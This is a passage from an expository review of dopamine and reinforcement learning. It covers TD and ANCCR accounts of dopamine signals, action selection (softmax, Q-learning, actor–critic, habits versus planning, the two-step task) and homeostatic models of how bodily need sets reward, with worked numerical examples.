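The model predicts that ramps should fade with long practice, but the evidence conflicts. They did fade in one experiment with mice on a track, but *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release*, a 2023 study of rats, found ramps that stayed stable over 14 days of training. Those rats had no changing cue to show how close the food was. Ramps appeared when rats had to act to get the food, but not in rats that got it without acting. None of the simulations that Petrova describes varied the time between trials, so Floeder and colleagues' result still needs an explanation in this model. A more direct test would be to switch off the frontal brain circuits that may hold the map and see whether the ramps disappear.

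### Which reward, and which neurons

A TD error cannot teach an animal which food a cue predicts, but several experiments suggest that dopamine helps with this too. In Seitz, Hoang and colleagues' *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), a cue came just after a particular reward instead of before it. From this order, animals learn to link the cue with that reward and also learn that no more of it is on the way. Silencing VTA dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue abolished both kinds of learning. Control tests showed that the silencing had not made the cue unpleasant or harder to notice.

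In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained rats with two cues, each followed by a different food, and then also gave them one of the foods without a cue. If the rats had learned only a single value for waiting, the extra food should have raised that value and made both cues less of an improvement over it. But the rats lost interest only in the cue for the food they were also getting without a cue.

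A defender of the error account can reply that the brain computes a separate error for each type of reward. Suppose a rat expects a banana pellet worth 1 and gets a chocolate pellet worth 1. The ordinary TD error is 0, so the rat should learn nothing. With separate errors, the banana error is −1 and the chocolate error is +1, so the rat learns that the food has changed. Separate errors can also explain what Garr and colleagues found, because the extra food raises the value of waiting only for that type of reward. Qian and colleagues reproduced the result with TD models of their own. This reply keeps the prediction error but gives up the claim that all dopamine neurons broadcast the same one.

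Dopamine neurons differ, partly according to where their fibres end. Those that reach the rear of the striatum strengthen the avoidance of threats, which is hard to reconcile with a signal that things have gone better than expected. The Conversation's *Dopamine is a brain chemical famously linked to mood and pleasure* describes a genetic type that tracks movement and becomes active when a mouse speeds up. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* reported that specialized neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, which helps an animal associate a flavour with the nutrients that follow it.

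One response is to limit the prediction-error hypothesis to dopamine that reaches the nucleus accumbens and its surroundings, where Qian and colleagues found similar signals at all six sites they recorded. But this narrower claim does not avoid the results of Jeong and colleagues, who chose the nucleus accumbens for their tests because the evidence for prediction errors is strongest there.

Dopamine in the same area also affects learning before any reward is involved. While an animal is getting used to a cue with no outcome, the TD error is 0, so TD learning explains latent inhibition no better than the Rescorla–Wagner rule does. Yet *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (2022) reports that changing the dopamine response to the cue during that period could either speed up or slow down later learning. Some of its researchers think dopamine signals how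 noticeable or important an event seems, and so how much the animal learns about it. In ANCCR, the early exposure makes the cue common, so it needs more pairings to stand out as a cause.

### What would count as a refutation

Uchida thinks that most of the experiments against TD learning refute only simple versions of it. TD learning is a family of models, and he argues that a fair test has to target their shared prediction that dopamine follows the change in value from one moment to the next. It would count against the whole family if an animal's expectations suddenly improved and its dopamine did not rise, or rose and stayed high for as long as the expectations did. Uchida compares the theory to the ideal gas law, which physicists still find useful even though no real gas obeys it exactly.

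The critics are less willing to accept a theory that can adapt to almost any result. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* calls for models that experiments could prove wrong, and Jeong and colleagues think their experiments have already ruled out TD learning with the usual choices of states. Nobody disputes the early recordings. The neuroscientist Erin Calipari told The Transmitter that those data were sound, but that better tools have since changed how researchers interpret them.

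ANCCR is easier to refute because it has to predict nearly the same dopamine response for any two schedules with the same rates of cues and rewards. Qian and colleagues found that this prediction fails. Uchida adds that the dopamine dip after a missing reward is deeper when the reward was more likely, and that ANCCR needs extra assumptions to reproduce this. If Namboodiri's group changes the model to fit these results, the group will be using the same freedom that it objects to in TD learning.

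Networks like those Qian and colleagues trained could remove some of that freedom to choose states. An experimenter could train a network with TD errors on a planned reward schedule and publish its predictions before testing any mice on it. Nobody has yet shown that such a network would learn ten times as much from each reward when rewards come a tenth as often. If it did not, defenders of TD learning could no longer blame the result on a poor choice of states.

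## Choosing actions: habit, planning and instinctive responses

Whichever theory of dopamine is right, an animal that can predict food still has to choose what to do. It has reason to sometimes try actions other than the one it currently values most, because its first estimates rest on little experience. A rat that always pressed the lever it valued most might never find out that the other lever gives more food.

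Many models therefore use the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones. For two actions, A and B, with values Q(A) and Q(B), the rule is:

chance of A = e^(β × Q(A)) ÷ [e^(β × Q(A)) + e^(β × Q(B))]

Here e is about 2.718, and β (beta) determines how strongly the values influence the choice. Suppose pressing the left lever has a value of 1, pressing the right has a value of 0.5, and β is 2. The two terms are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the rat presses the left lever 73% of the time. With β at 0 it would choose at random, and with β at 10 it would press the left lever more than 99% of the time.

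With a low β, the rat gives up some food now but learns more about the right lever; as β rises, it relies more on what it already knows. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and they often raise β as an agent gains experience. Doubling both values has the same effect on choices as doubling β, so a researcher who sees only the choices cannot tell whether a rat values food more or explores less.

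The agent can learn the value of each action with a version of the TD error. Suppose a rat enters a room where pressing a lever is worth 1 and grooming is worth 0.2, and then grooms. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the value of the best available action, so with γ = 0.9 it moves the value of entering the room toward 0.9. SARSA, a variant, uses the value of the action the rat actually takes, so it moves the value of entering toward 0.18. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of actions under the best policy, while SARSA estimates their value under the rat's own policy, including its mistakes.

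### Actor–critic learning

An agent can also learn what to do without storing a value for each action. The pole-balancing program of 1983 worked in this way, and researchers now call its two components the critic and the actor. The critic learns the value of each state. The actor stores a preference for each action in each state, and the agent chooses by those preferences. One TD error, δ, trains both. The critic corrects the state's value as in ordinary TD learning, and the actor changes its preference for the action just taken by the same rule:

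new preference(action) = old preference(action) + α × δ

Suppose a rat reaches a junction with a value of 0.5. Turning left leads to a room worth 1, and turning right leads to a dead end worth 0. There is no food at the junction. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let both preferences start at 0. The rat turns left, and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The preference for left rises to 0.2, and the value of the junction rises to 0.7. Next time the rat turns right, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, and the preference for right falls to −0.35. With β = 2, the softmax rule now gives a 75% chance of turning left.

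The rat has improved its choices at a place where it never received a reward, because moving into a better state produces a positive error. This is how the method handles the credit-assignment problem. Niv notes, however, that actor–critic methods do not always find the best policy.

Some neuroscientists place the critic in the lower (ventral) striatum and the actor in the upper (dorsal) striatum, with dopamine neurons sending an error signal to each. John O'Doherty and colleagues supported this in 2004 with brain scans of people. The scans showed error signals in the ventral striatum alone when people only had to predict rewards, and in the dorsal striatum too when they had to choose actions to get the rewards.

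Recordings from single neurons fit the actor-critic model less well. In one experiment that Niv reviews, monkeys chose between two cues that predicted juice with different probabilities. Their dopamine neurons responded according to the cue the monkey was going to choose, seconds before it could act on that choice. An ordinary critic assigns one value to the whole situation, so its signal would not depend on the coming choice. The monkeys' responses fitted SARSA best, while those in a study of rats fitted Q-learning best. The two studies differed in species, task and amount of training, so they do not settle which rule the brain uses.

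In a more detailed proposal, the actor includes two types of striatal neuron, D1 neurons that promote an action and D2 neurons that hold it back. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, the dopamine released by an unexpected reward strengthens connections to D1 neurons that were active just beforehand, which would make the animal more likely to repeat what it just did. In the usual version of the theory, a dip in dopamine strengthens connections to D2 neurons. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) describes an experiment in which connections to D1 neurons grew only when dopamine arrived within two seconds after the input. This short window resembles an eligibility trace.

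In the mice that Campbell's team studied, however, D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens stored predicted value, which is the critic's role rather than the actor's. The proposal therefore depends on where in the striatum a neuron lies as well as on its type.

### The test for goal-directed action

The rat at the junction turns left because left turns have been followed by positive reward prediction errors. Its stored preference doesn't record that there is food on the left, or which food it is. Psychologists such as Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call an action goal-directed only if it depends on the animal's knowledge of what the action brings and its current desire for that outcome.

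Watching a hungry rat press a lever cannot show whether its pressing meets these conditions. Psychologists therefore use outcome devaluation, a procedure that changes how much an animal wants the outcome without giving it any new experience of the action. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard version. A rat learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats one of the flavours. The rat then returns to the levers, which no longer deliver food.

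The test withholds food because a rat that got the pellets paired with illness again could learn directly to stop pressing for them. It includes a second lever because illness might make the rat press less in general. Only a rat that connects each lever with its own flavour has a reason to avoid one lever more than the other.

Suppose that both levers had a value of 0.9 before the illness, and that the pellets from the left lever are now worth nothing to the rat. A model-free agent chooses by stored values, which are still 0.9 for each lever, so it presses them equally often. A model-based agent predicts which flavour each lever will bring and uses that flavour's current value, so it compares 0 with 0.9. With β = 2, it presses the right lever 86% of the time.

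Instead of pairing the outcome with illness, the experimenter can let an animal eat or drink its fill of it shortly before the test. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, used this method to test mice that pressed a lever for water. After free access to water, the mice stopped making the large presses that earned it. With only one lever, this could partly reflect a general loss of motivation, so a rat's choice between two levers is stronger evidence that the animal is pursuing a goal.

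In experiments of this kind, rats with moderate training avoid the lever for the spoiled food, but rats with much more training often press it anyway. Psychologists call this inflexible pressing a habit. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that goal-directed actions come from a model-based system and habits from a model-free one, and that the brain follows whichever system's estimate is more reliable at the time.

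Planning can make good use of a small amount of experience, but it becomes slow and error-prone when the animal has to look far ahead. With two actions to choose from at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten actions. Stored values are quick to use but need many trials to become accurate. An animal should therefore plan early in training and rely on stored values later.

The theory also explains why rats form habits more readily on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses faster earns more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so many rates of pressing earn nearly the same amount. Niv argues that what a rat learns from one rate of pressing therefore applies to the others, so its stored values become reliable sooner.

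The two kinds of action also depend on different parts of the brain. Balleine's laboratory linked goal-directed pressing in rats to the inner part of the dorsal striatum and habitual pressing to the outer part. This supports the idea of two systems but does not prove that habits rely on stored values. A rat that keeps pressing for spoiled food might instead be repeating a movement that no longer depends on value.

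### Latent learning

Devaluation tests whether an animal uses what it knows about an outcome. The American psychologist Edward Tolman asked whether animals can gain such knowledge without reward. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group always found food at the end and gradually made fewer wrong turns. Another group found no food for the first ten days and improved little. On the eleventh day these rats found food, and on the next day they made about as few errors as the rats that had always been fed. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had had no reason to use it, and he called this latent learning.

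A simple TD agent would improve more slowly. Value moves back only one state per run, so the agent would need at least 14 runs with food before the first choice point gained any value. Eligibility traces could spread the credit over the whole route in one run, but wrong turns would get some of it too. An agent with a map needs to learn only one new fact, the location of the food.

Jan Gläscher and colleagues tested something similar in people. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, participants first learned which choices led to which situations, and only then learned how much each situation was worth. Their first choices after that were already sensible, which was possible only by planning, but the influence of planning declined quickly.

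Dopamine may also contribute to this kind of learning. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned to predict neutral cues that had not yet been linked to any reward. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum followed errors in these predictions too. If this error signal also helps to build the map, dopamine is not limited to the model-free system.

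### The two-step task

A devaluation test measures the response to only one change in an outcome's value. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a task in which the values kept changing. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to one coloured screen 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, and the other symbol did the reverse. On the coloured screen, they chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

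Suppose the coloured screens are green and blue, and each is worth 0.5. A person chooses symbol A, which usually leads to green, but this time it leads to blue and she wins money. Blue's value rises to 0.7. A planner now works out that A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and that B, which usually leads to blue, is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. She should switch to B, even though A has just led to a win. An agent that simply reinforces rewarded choices would be more likely to choose A again. The two strategies lead to different tendencies after each kind of trial:

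| Last trial | Reinforcing the first choice | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

People's choices showed both patterns. In a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. In brain scans, the error signal in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of value, though Daw and colleagues had expected it to be purely model-free. The signal reflected model-based values more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner, but critics have since argued that flaws in the analysis produced the mixed signal.

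The task became popular, but later work raised doubts about how to interpret the choices. Akam and colleagues showed in simulations that planning gives no advantage over simple model-free learning in the original version. With the best settings, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. In a simpler version with a clearer difference between good and bad options, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

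They also showed that an agent can seem to plan when it doesn't. It could treat the events of the last trial as a cue and learn four fixed responses, such as "after a win on blue, choose B" and "after no win on blue, choose A". These are the same choices the planner makes in the table, but the agent can learn them from reward alone, as it would learn to press a lever after a tone. This is a particular concern with animals that get long training.

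People can also appear to use stored values when they are planning. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes an experiment whose participants seemed to have misunderstood the task. When the researchers replaced the abstract instructions with a story about causes and effects, all evidence of model-free learning disappeared. They argue that a person who plans with a wrong idea of the task can look like someone who mixes the two strategies. For example, someone who thinks symbol A itself brings luck will choose it again after any win.

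Castro-Rodrigues and Akam (2022) told 67 healthy volunteers almost nothing about the task. In the first of three sessions, the volunteers tended to repeat choices that had led to rewards, whether or not those choices had been followed by the usual screen event. By the third session, only ten showed clear evidence of planning. Planning became much more common once the experimenters explained the task. The researchers also tested three models of planners with false beliefs about the task, and all three fitted the earlier choices worse than the standard models did. People could have held other false beliefs, but misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain all model-free behaviour.

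Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the second key faster after a common event (about 0.40 seconds) than after a rare one (0.51 seconds). They had learned a model of what usually followed their choice and used it to prepare, but they showed no clear sign of using it to choose.

The division between slow planning and fast habit is not so clear either. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) found that a second mental task no longer disrupted planning once people had practised the two-step task. The participants may have learned to plan with less effort, or replaced planning with the kind of fixed responses that Akam and colleagues described.

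### Habits built by repetition

In the standard account, a habit forms because an action has often led to reward. A habit could also form just because the animal has often taken the action. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found evidence for this second process in mice. They looked for an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted.

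Suppose a mouse turns left half the time when it hears a high sound, so the prediction for left is 0.5. It turns left, and the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction rises to 0.75. If the mouse turns left again, the error is only 0.25. The calculation doesn't include reward, so the link between sound and action would grow whether or not the turn brought water.

The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one port if most were high and to another if most were low. The team measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear end. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It barely responded to the reward, and a larger or smaller reward than usual made no significant difference. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned the task. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise,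 the response to the same movement grew again, as expected if the new sound did not predict that movement.

Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to stimulate dopamine release there as mice made their choices. The mice came to favour the side paired with stimulation over a session, but not immediately on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine seemed to reinforce the action rather than trigger it. The mice also did not seek out a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests it was not rewarding.

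An agent that learned only from action prediction errors would keep repeating whatever it already did, good or bad. In simulations, such an agent never learned the task. Adding an ordinary reward-based learner solved this, and the pair learned faster than the reward-based learner alone. Reward first guided the agent to the right action, and repetition then strengthened it. In mice, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training. The effect grew once the mice were right on more than about 65% of trials, and silencing D1 neurons pushed their choices in the opposite direction from silencing D2 neurons.

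Such a habit would survive devaluation because it involves no stored value, whereas in the model-free account the animal keeps pressing because its stored value is out of date. A standard devaluation test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Not all habit learning seems to work this way. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, recorded dopamine in the outer dorsal striatum, the area that Balleine's group linked to habit. Their mice turned a wheel left or right depending on where a picture appeared. Dopamine there responded to rewards and barely to the movement. Some mice learned to use the pictures on only one side and made the other choice when they saw nothing there. In these mice, dopamine came to respond to the pictures they used but not to the others, even when they chose correctly as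 often for both. The signal therefore looked like a reward prediction error based on only part of the available information. The tail of the striatum may be a special case, because dopamine there also responds to threats, possibly because a different set of neurons releases it.

### How fast to act

An animal chooses not only what to do but also how fast to do it. Niv (2007), in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, treats speed as a balance between two costs. Acting quickly takes effort, while acting slowly delays every later reward. If an action takes τ (tau) seconds, its cost is:

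cost = C ÷ τ + R × τ

Here C measures how tiring it is to hurry, and R is the average reward the animal earns per second, after subtracting effort. The cost is lowest when τ is the square root of C ÷ R.

Suppose a rat has been earning four pellets a minute, or one every 15 seconds. If it spends five seconds on a press, it gives up the third of a pellet it could have earned in that time. If C is 0.6, the total loss is 0.67 for a one-second press, 0.4 for a three-second press and 0.45 for a five-second press, so three seconds is best. If each pellet became worth four times as much, the best time would fall to 1.5 seconds.

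Hunger makes pellets worth more and so raises R. Because R is the reward lost per unit of time spent on any action, a hungry rat should do everything faster, including grooming and pulling a chain for water. This general speeding up is separate from hunger's other effect, which is to direct the rat toward food.

Niv proposed that tonic dopamine, the steady background level of dopamine in the striatum, represents the average reward, R. The brain could compute R by averaging the brief prediction errors. Without discounting, rises and falls in value cancel out over a repeated series of states, so the average error equals the average reward. The proposal would explain why amphetamine, which raises dopamine, makes animals respond faster, and why the loss of dopamine in Parkinson's disease makes people slow.

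*Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* found the opposite relationship in animals that had to wait for the right moment before licking. During periods with more reward, their background dopamine signals were lower and they licked later. But these animals tended to lose rewards by licking early, so the link between dopamine and reward rate may depend on whether acting quickly brings more reward.

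Brief changes in dopamine seem to matter less for the speed of a movement already under way. Liu and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons on one side of the brain in some of their mice, which then made fewer and weaker presses with the opposite paw. The drug levodopa restored their pressing and, in separate recordings, raised the background level of dopamine without restoring its rapid fluctuations. In mice with intact dopamine neurons, the team silenced the neurons for two seconds or stimulated them for one second on about 30% of trials. Neither changed the speed or size of the presses, although the stimulation was strong enough to reinforce an action. The mice did press harder and faster when they had to make larger presses for the same water, so the test could detect changes in vigour.

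Other experiments show that fast changes in dopamine can affect whether an animal starts to move. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* reviews several in which stimulating dopamine neurons made movement more likely, though only on some trials. It concludes that rapid dopamine signals contribute more to learning than to movement. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* suggests a larger role in movement, because reaching movements sped up or slowed down midway when the outlook for reward suddenly improved or worsened. But the evidence is a change in movement, and dopamine is only a possible explanation for it.

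### Instinctive responses that override learning

A cue for food can also make a rat press a lever faster, even when pressing has no effect on whether the cue appears. The cue seems to energize the rat because it predicts food, not because of anything the rat has learned about the lever. Some predictions trigger a specific innate response, such as approaching food or freezing when threatened. The animal learns what the cue predicts but does not have to learn the response. These responses, which psychologists call Pavlovian, can work against what the animal has learned to do for reward.

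In 1961, Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertising, described a raccoon they had taught to pick up coins and drop them into a box for food. The raccoon managed one coin, but with two it spent long periods rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", but over several weeks they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. This delayed their food, and making them hungrier did not help. One pig became so slow that it did not earn enough food in a day.

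If food came only after a finished delivery, a reward-learning agent should have dropped these detours. The animals probably began to treat the coins like food because the coins had come to predict it. Raccoons rub and wash what they eat, and pigs dig for food with their snouts. More training made the coins better predictors of food, so it could make the problem worse.

A 1969 experiment with pigeons illustrates the conflict. David and Harriet Williams lit up a disc shortly before giving pigeons grain, but withheld the grain if a pigeon pecked the disc. Many pigeons kept pecking anyway and lost much of their food.

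People show a milder form of the same conflict in go/no-go tasks. In a version that Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues published in 2012, participants saw one of four pictures on each trial and either pressed a button or held still. They could win money with two of the pictures and lose it with the other two. In each pair, pressing was the better response to one picture and holding still to the other. People easily learned to press to win money but had much more trouble learning to hold still to win it. When they were trying to avoid a loss, they found it easier to hold still than to press.

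Modellers explain this by adding part of the picture's own value to the value of pressing:

strength of pressing = Q(press) + π × V(picture)

Here π (pi) measures the strength of the instinctive response. Suppose holding still wins 1 point 80% of the time and pressing wins it 20% of the time, so the action values are 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 2 and no instinctive response, a person holds still on 77% of trials. If the picture is worth about 0.6 and π is 0.5, the instinctive response adds 0.3 to the value of pressing, and she holds still on only 65% of trials, although she has learned both action values correctly. A picture that threatens a loss has a negative value, so under the same formula she is less likely to press, even when pressing would keep her money safe.

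## Innate drives: how bodily need sets reward

A pellet that a hungry rat works hard for may be worth nothing to the same rat after a large meal. A model that gives every pellet a fixed reward cannot explain this. In 1943, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a lack of something the body needs, such as food, water or warmth, produces a drive that pushes the animal to act. In his theory, an outcome is rewarding because it reduces the drive.

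Drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. One attraction was that it avoided a circular definition of reward by tying reward to bodily deficits, which an experimenter can measure before the animal does anything. If a reward is defined as whatever an animal seeks, saying that animals seek rewards explains nothing.

### Sweetness without calories, and food without taste

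Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so it cannot reduce hunger. In *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, Cassano, Barrile and colleagues (2025) gave mice a bottle of saccharin solution and a bottle of water overnight. About 85% of what the mice drank was saccharin solution. The researchers then cut some of the mice's food to 40% of the normal amount and offered saccharin for four hours a day before feeding. The underfed mice drank more and more of it over the next few days, while well-fed mice did not.

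Hunger made the mice drink more saccharin, even though it could not relieve their hunger. The underfed mice got their food soon after the saccharin each day, so they may have learned that the sweet taste predicted food. But well-fed mice that had not been on this feeding schedule also drank more saccharin when the researchers activated the neurons in the hypothalamus that normally respond to hunger.

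Nutrients injected into a vein pose the opposite problem, because they reduce the deficit but animals do not find them rewarding. In 1969 David McFarland trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water. He then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in another. The first group soon switched to the yellow key, and pecked less as their thirst faded. The second group never did switch. Yet when McFarland gave birds water by both routes, they stopped pecking after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. The birds had learned what to do from the sensation of drinking, but stopped because of the water in their bodies.

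Hull's theory also failed to explain why people work for money and animals work for food signals, since neither reduces a bodily need. It could not explain why animals eat before they run short of energy or shiver before they get cold either, since they have no deficit to reduce at that point.

### Reward as a fall in drive

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) revived Hull's idea by using drive reduction as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Value then spreads from food to the signals and actions that lead to it, which explains how money can gain value without itself reducing a drive.

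Their model describes the body by a list of variables, such as blood glucose and temperature. Each has a current level, h, and a set point, h*, which is the level the body defends. The drive is a distance from the set points:

D = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The symbol Σ means to raise each variable's difference to the power n and then add up the results. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

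Suppose that energy is the only variable, with n = 4 and m = 3. The drive is then the deficit raised to the power 4/3. Here is what seven units of food are worth to three animals:

| Deficit before eating | Drive before | State after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 81 | 20 too low | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 too low | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 too high | 10.9 | −9.9 |

The same meal is most rewarding to the hungriest animal and punishing to one that is nearly full. Some earlier models multiplied the amount of food by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal was always better for a hungry animal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a meal's value rises with its size until the meal fills the deficit, and then falls.

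In this model, hunger increases the value of food only if n is larger than m. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the condition as m larger than n, which must be a mistake. With n = 3 and m = 4, the seven units would be worth 2.4 at a deficit of 27 and 3.8 at a deficit of 8, so the hungrier animal would value them less.

In this formula, one need can also reduce the reward from meeting another. Suppose the animal with an energy deficit of 8 is also 8 units short of water. Its drive is (8⁴ + 8⁴)^(1/3) = 20.2 before the meal and (1⁴ + 8⁴)^(1/3) = 16.0 after it. The meal's reward is 4.2 instead of 15, because most of the remaining drive comes from thirst. Real needs compete similarly. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

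Another consequence is that the animal prefers a certain amount of food to a gamble with the same average. An animal with a deficit of 8 gains a reward of 9.7 from four units of food. A gamble with equal chances of eight units and nothing also averages four units, but its expected reward is only 8, half the 16 that eight units would bring. Large deficits are disproportionately bad, so the animal does better by avoiding them, even if it has small ones more often.

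Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates the effect of food from its taste and smell and calculates the reward from that estimate. Saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the brain overestimate what it will do for the body. Food injected into a vein has no taste, so the estimate is zero. The assumption also explains how dopamine neurons can respond to juice at once, before the animal has digested it. It accounts for McFarland's results too, because the estimate determines the reward, while the water the body actually receives determines the deficit.

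An animal could inherit such estimates or learn them. A learned estimate should improve with experience, so saccharin should lose some of its appeal for an animal that never gets calories with it. But people would still eat dessert when full, even with an accurate estimate. Keramati and Gutkin therefore add a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty foods, regardless of the animal's need. If the drive is the square of the deficit and each portion contains K units of energy, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K. With T = 20 and K = 5, the animal behaves as if its set point were two units higher, and overeats.

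The bonus T fits the evidence that tasty food encourages overeating, but including it means abandoning part of the idea that bodily need sets reward. Hull's critics had argued that animals want some things for reasons other than need, and T is a reward that doesn't depend on need.

### Why the model needs discounting

An agent that maximizes reward in this model also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. The proof takes only a few lines. Let D0 be the drive at the start and D1, D2 and so on the drive after each step. The rewards are then D0 − D1, D1 − D2 and so on, and the return is:

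(D0 − D1) + γ(D1 − D2) + γ²(D2 − D3) + ... = D0 − (1 − γ) × (D1 + γD2 + γ²D3 + ...)

The return is D0 minus a fixed fraction of the last bracket, which is the discounted sum of all later drives. The agent cannot change D0, so the return is highest when that sum is lowest. If γ is 1, the fraction is zero, and every path that ends at the set point has the same return.

Three animals that all start with a drive of 10 and end at 0 illustrate the difference:

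| Drive at each step | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum of later drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 19 |
| 10, 30, 10, 0 | 10 | 6.1 | 39 |

Without discounting, the third animal earns as much total reward as the first, although it might have died before it recovered. It loses 20 when its drive rises to 30 and regains all 20 when the drive falls again. With discounting, the later gain counts for less, so it doesn't make up for the loss.

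Keramati and Gutkin see this as a reason why animals discount future rewards. The argument depends on their definition of reward, though. If the reward at each step were the negative of the current drive, instead of the fall in drive, an agent would stay close to its set point over any fixed period without discounting. The best reward function in the grid simulation by Singh's team was partly of this kind, since it penalized the agent for every step it spent thirsty.

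A learner also has to find out that extreme states are bad before one kills it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps, it never got more than 40 units from the set point. Each step outward brought a small punishment, which made the agent less likely to take that step again. This works if danger builds up gradually, but it would not protect an animal from a sudden danger such as a poisonous berry.

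### Preparing for a need that has not arrived

Alcohol lowers body temperature. In 1980 James Mansfield and Christopher Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. On the first day the rats' temperature dropped sharply, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

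A rat that warms up before the alcohol takes effect moves away from its set point, so on Hull's theory it is punishing itself. Over a longer period, though, the discounted sum of its drives is lower. Suppose alcohol lowers temperature by two degrees one step after the signal, while the learned response raises it by one degree during both steps. Using the power 4/3 again, a rat that does nothing has drives of 0 and 2.52, which give a discounted sum of 2.27. A rat that responds is one degree too warm and then one degree too cold, so its drives are 1 and 1, and the sum is 1.9. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the response in this way.

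Some physiologists instead explain anticipation by a moving set point, an idea known as allostasis. When cold is expected, the target temperature rises and body temperature rises with it. Keramati and Gutkin argue that in this theory the response to a signal for cold is only a reflex, whereas their model lets an animal learn any useful action. For example, a rat should learn to press a lever for warmth when it hears the signal, before it feels cold.

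Fever is harder to explain, because the body stays away from its usual temperature for days. Yoshida and colleagues point out that bodily variables affect one another, so an agent may do best by letting one get worse for a while. A higher temperature helps the immune system clear an infection, which can reduce the total deviation over the whole illness.

Other researchers doubt that the body has set points. Body weight, for instance, might stay steady because the processes that raise it and those that lower it balance at some level. Keramati and Gutkin reply that a drive function can always describe such a balance, with its lowest point at the level where the processes balance. This description is enough to predict behaviour, but it leaves open whether the brain represents a target.

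### How hunger reaches the dopamine neurons

The hunger neurons in the saccharin experiment are called AgRP neurons, after a protein they release. They lie in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus and become active when the body is short of energy. Activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. They also increase the dopamine response to food, but they have no direct connections to the dopamine neurons of the VTA.

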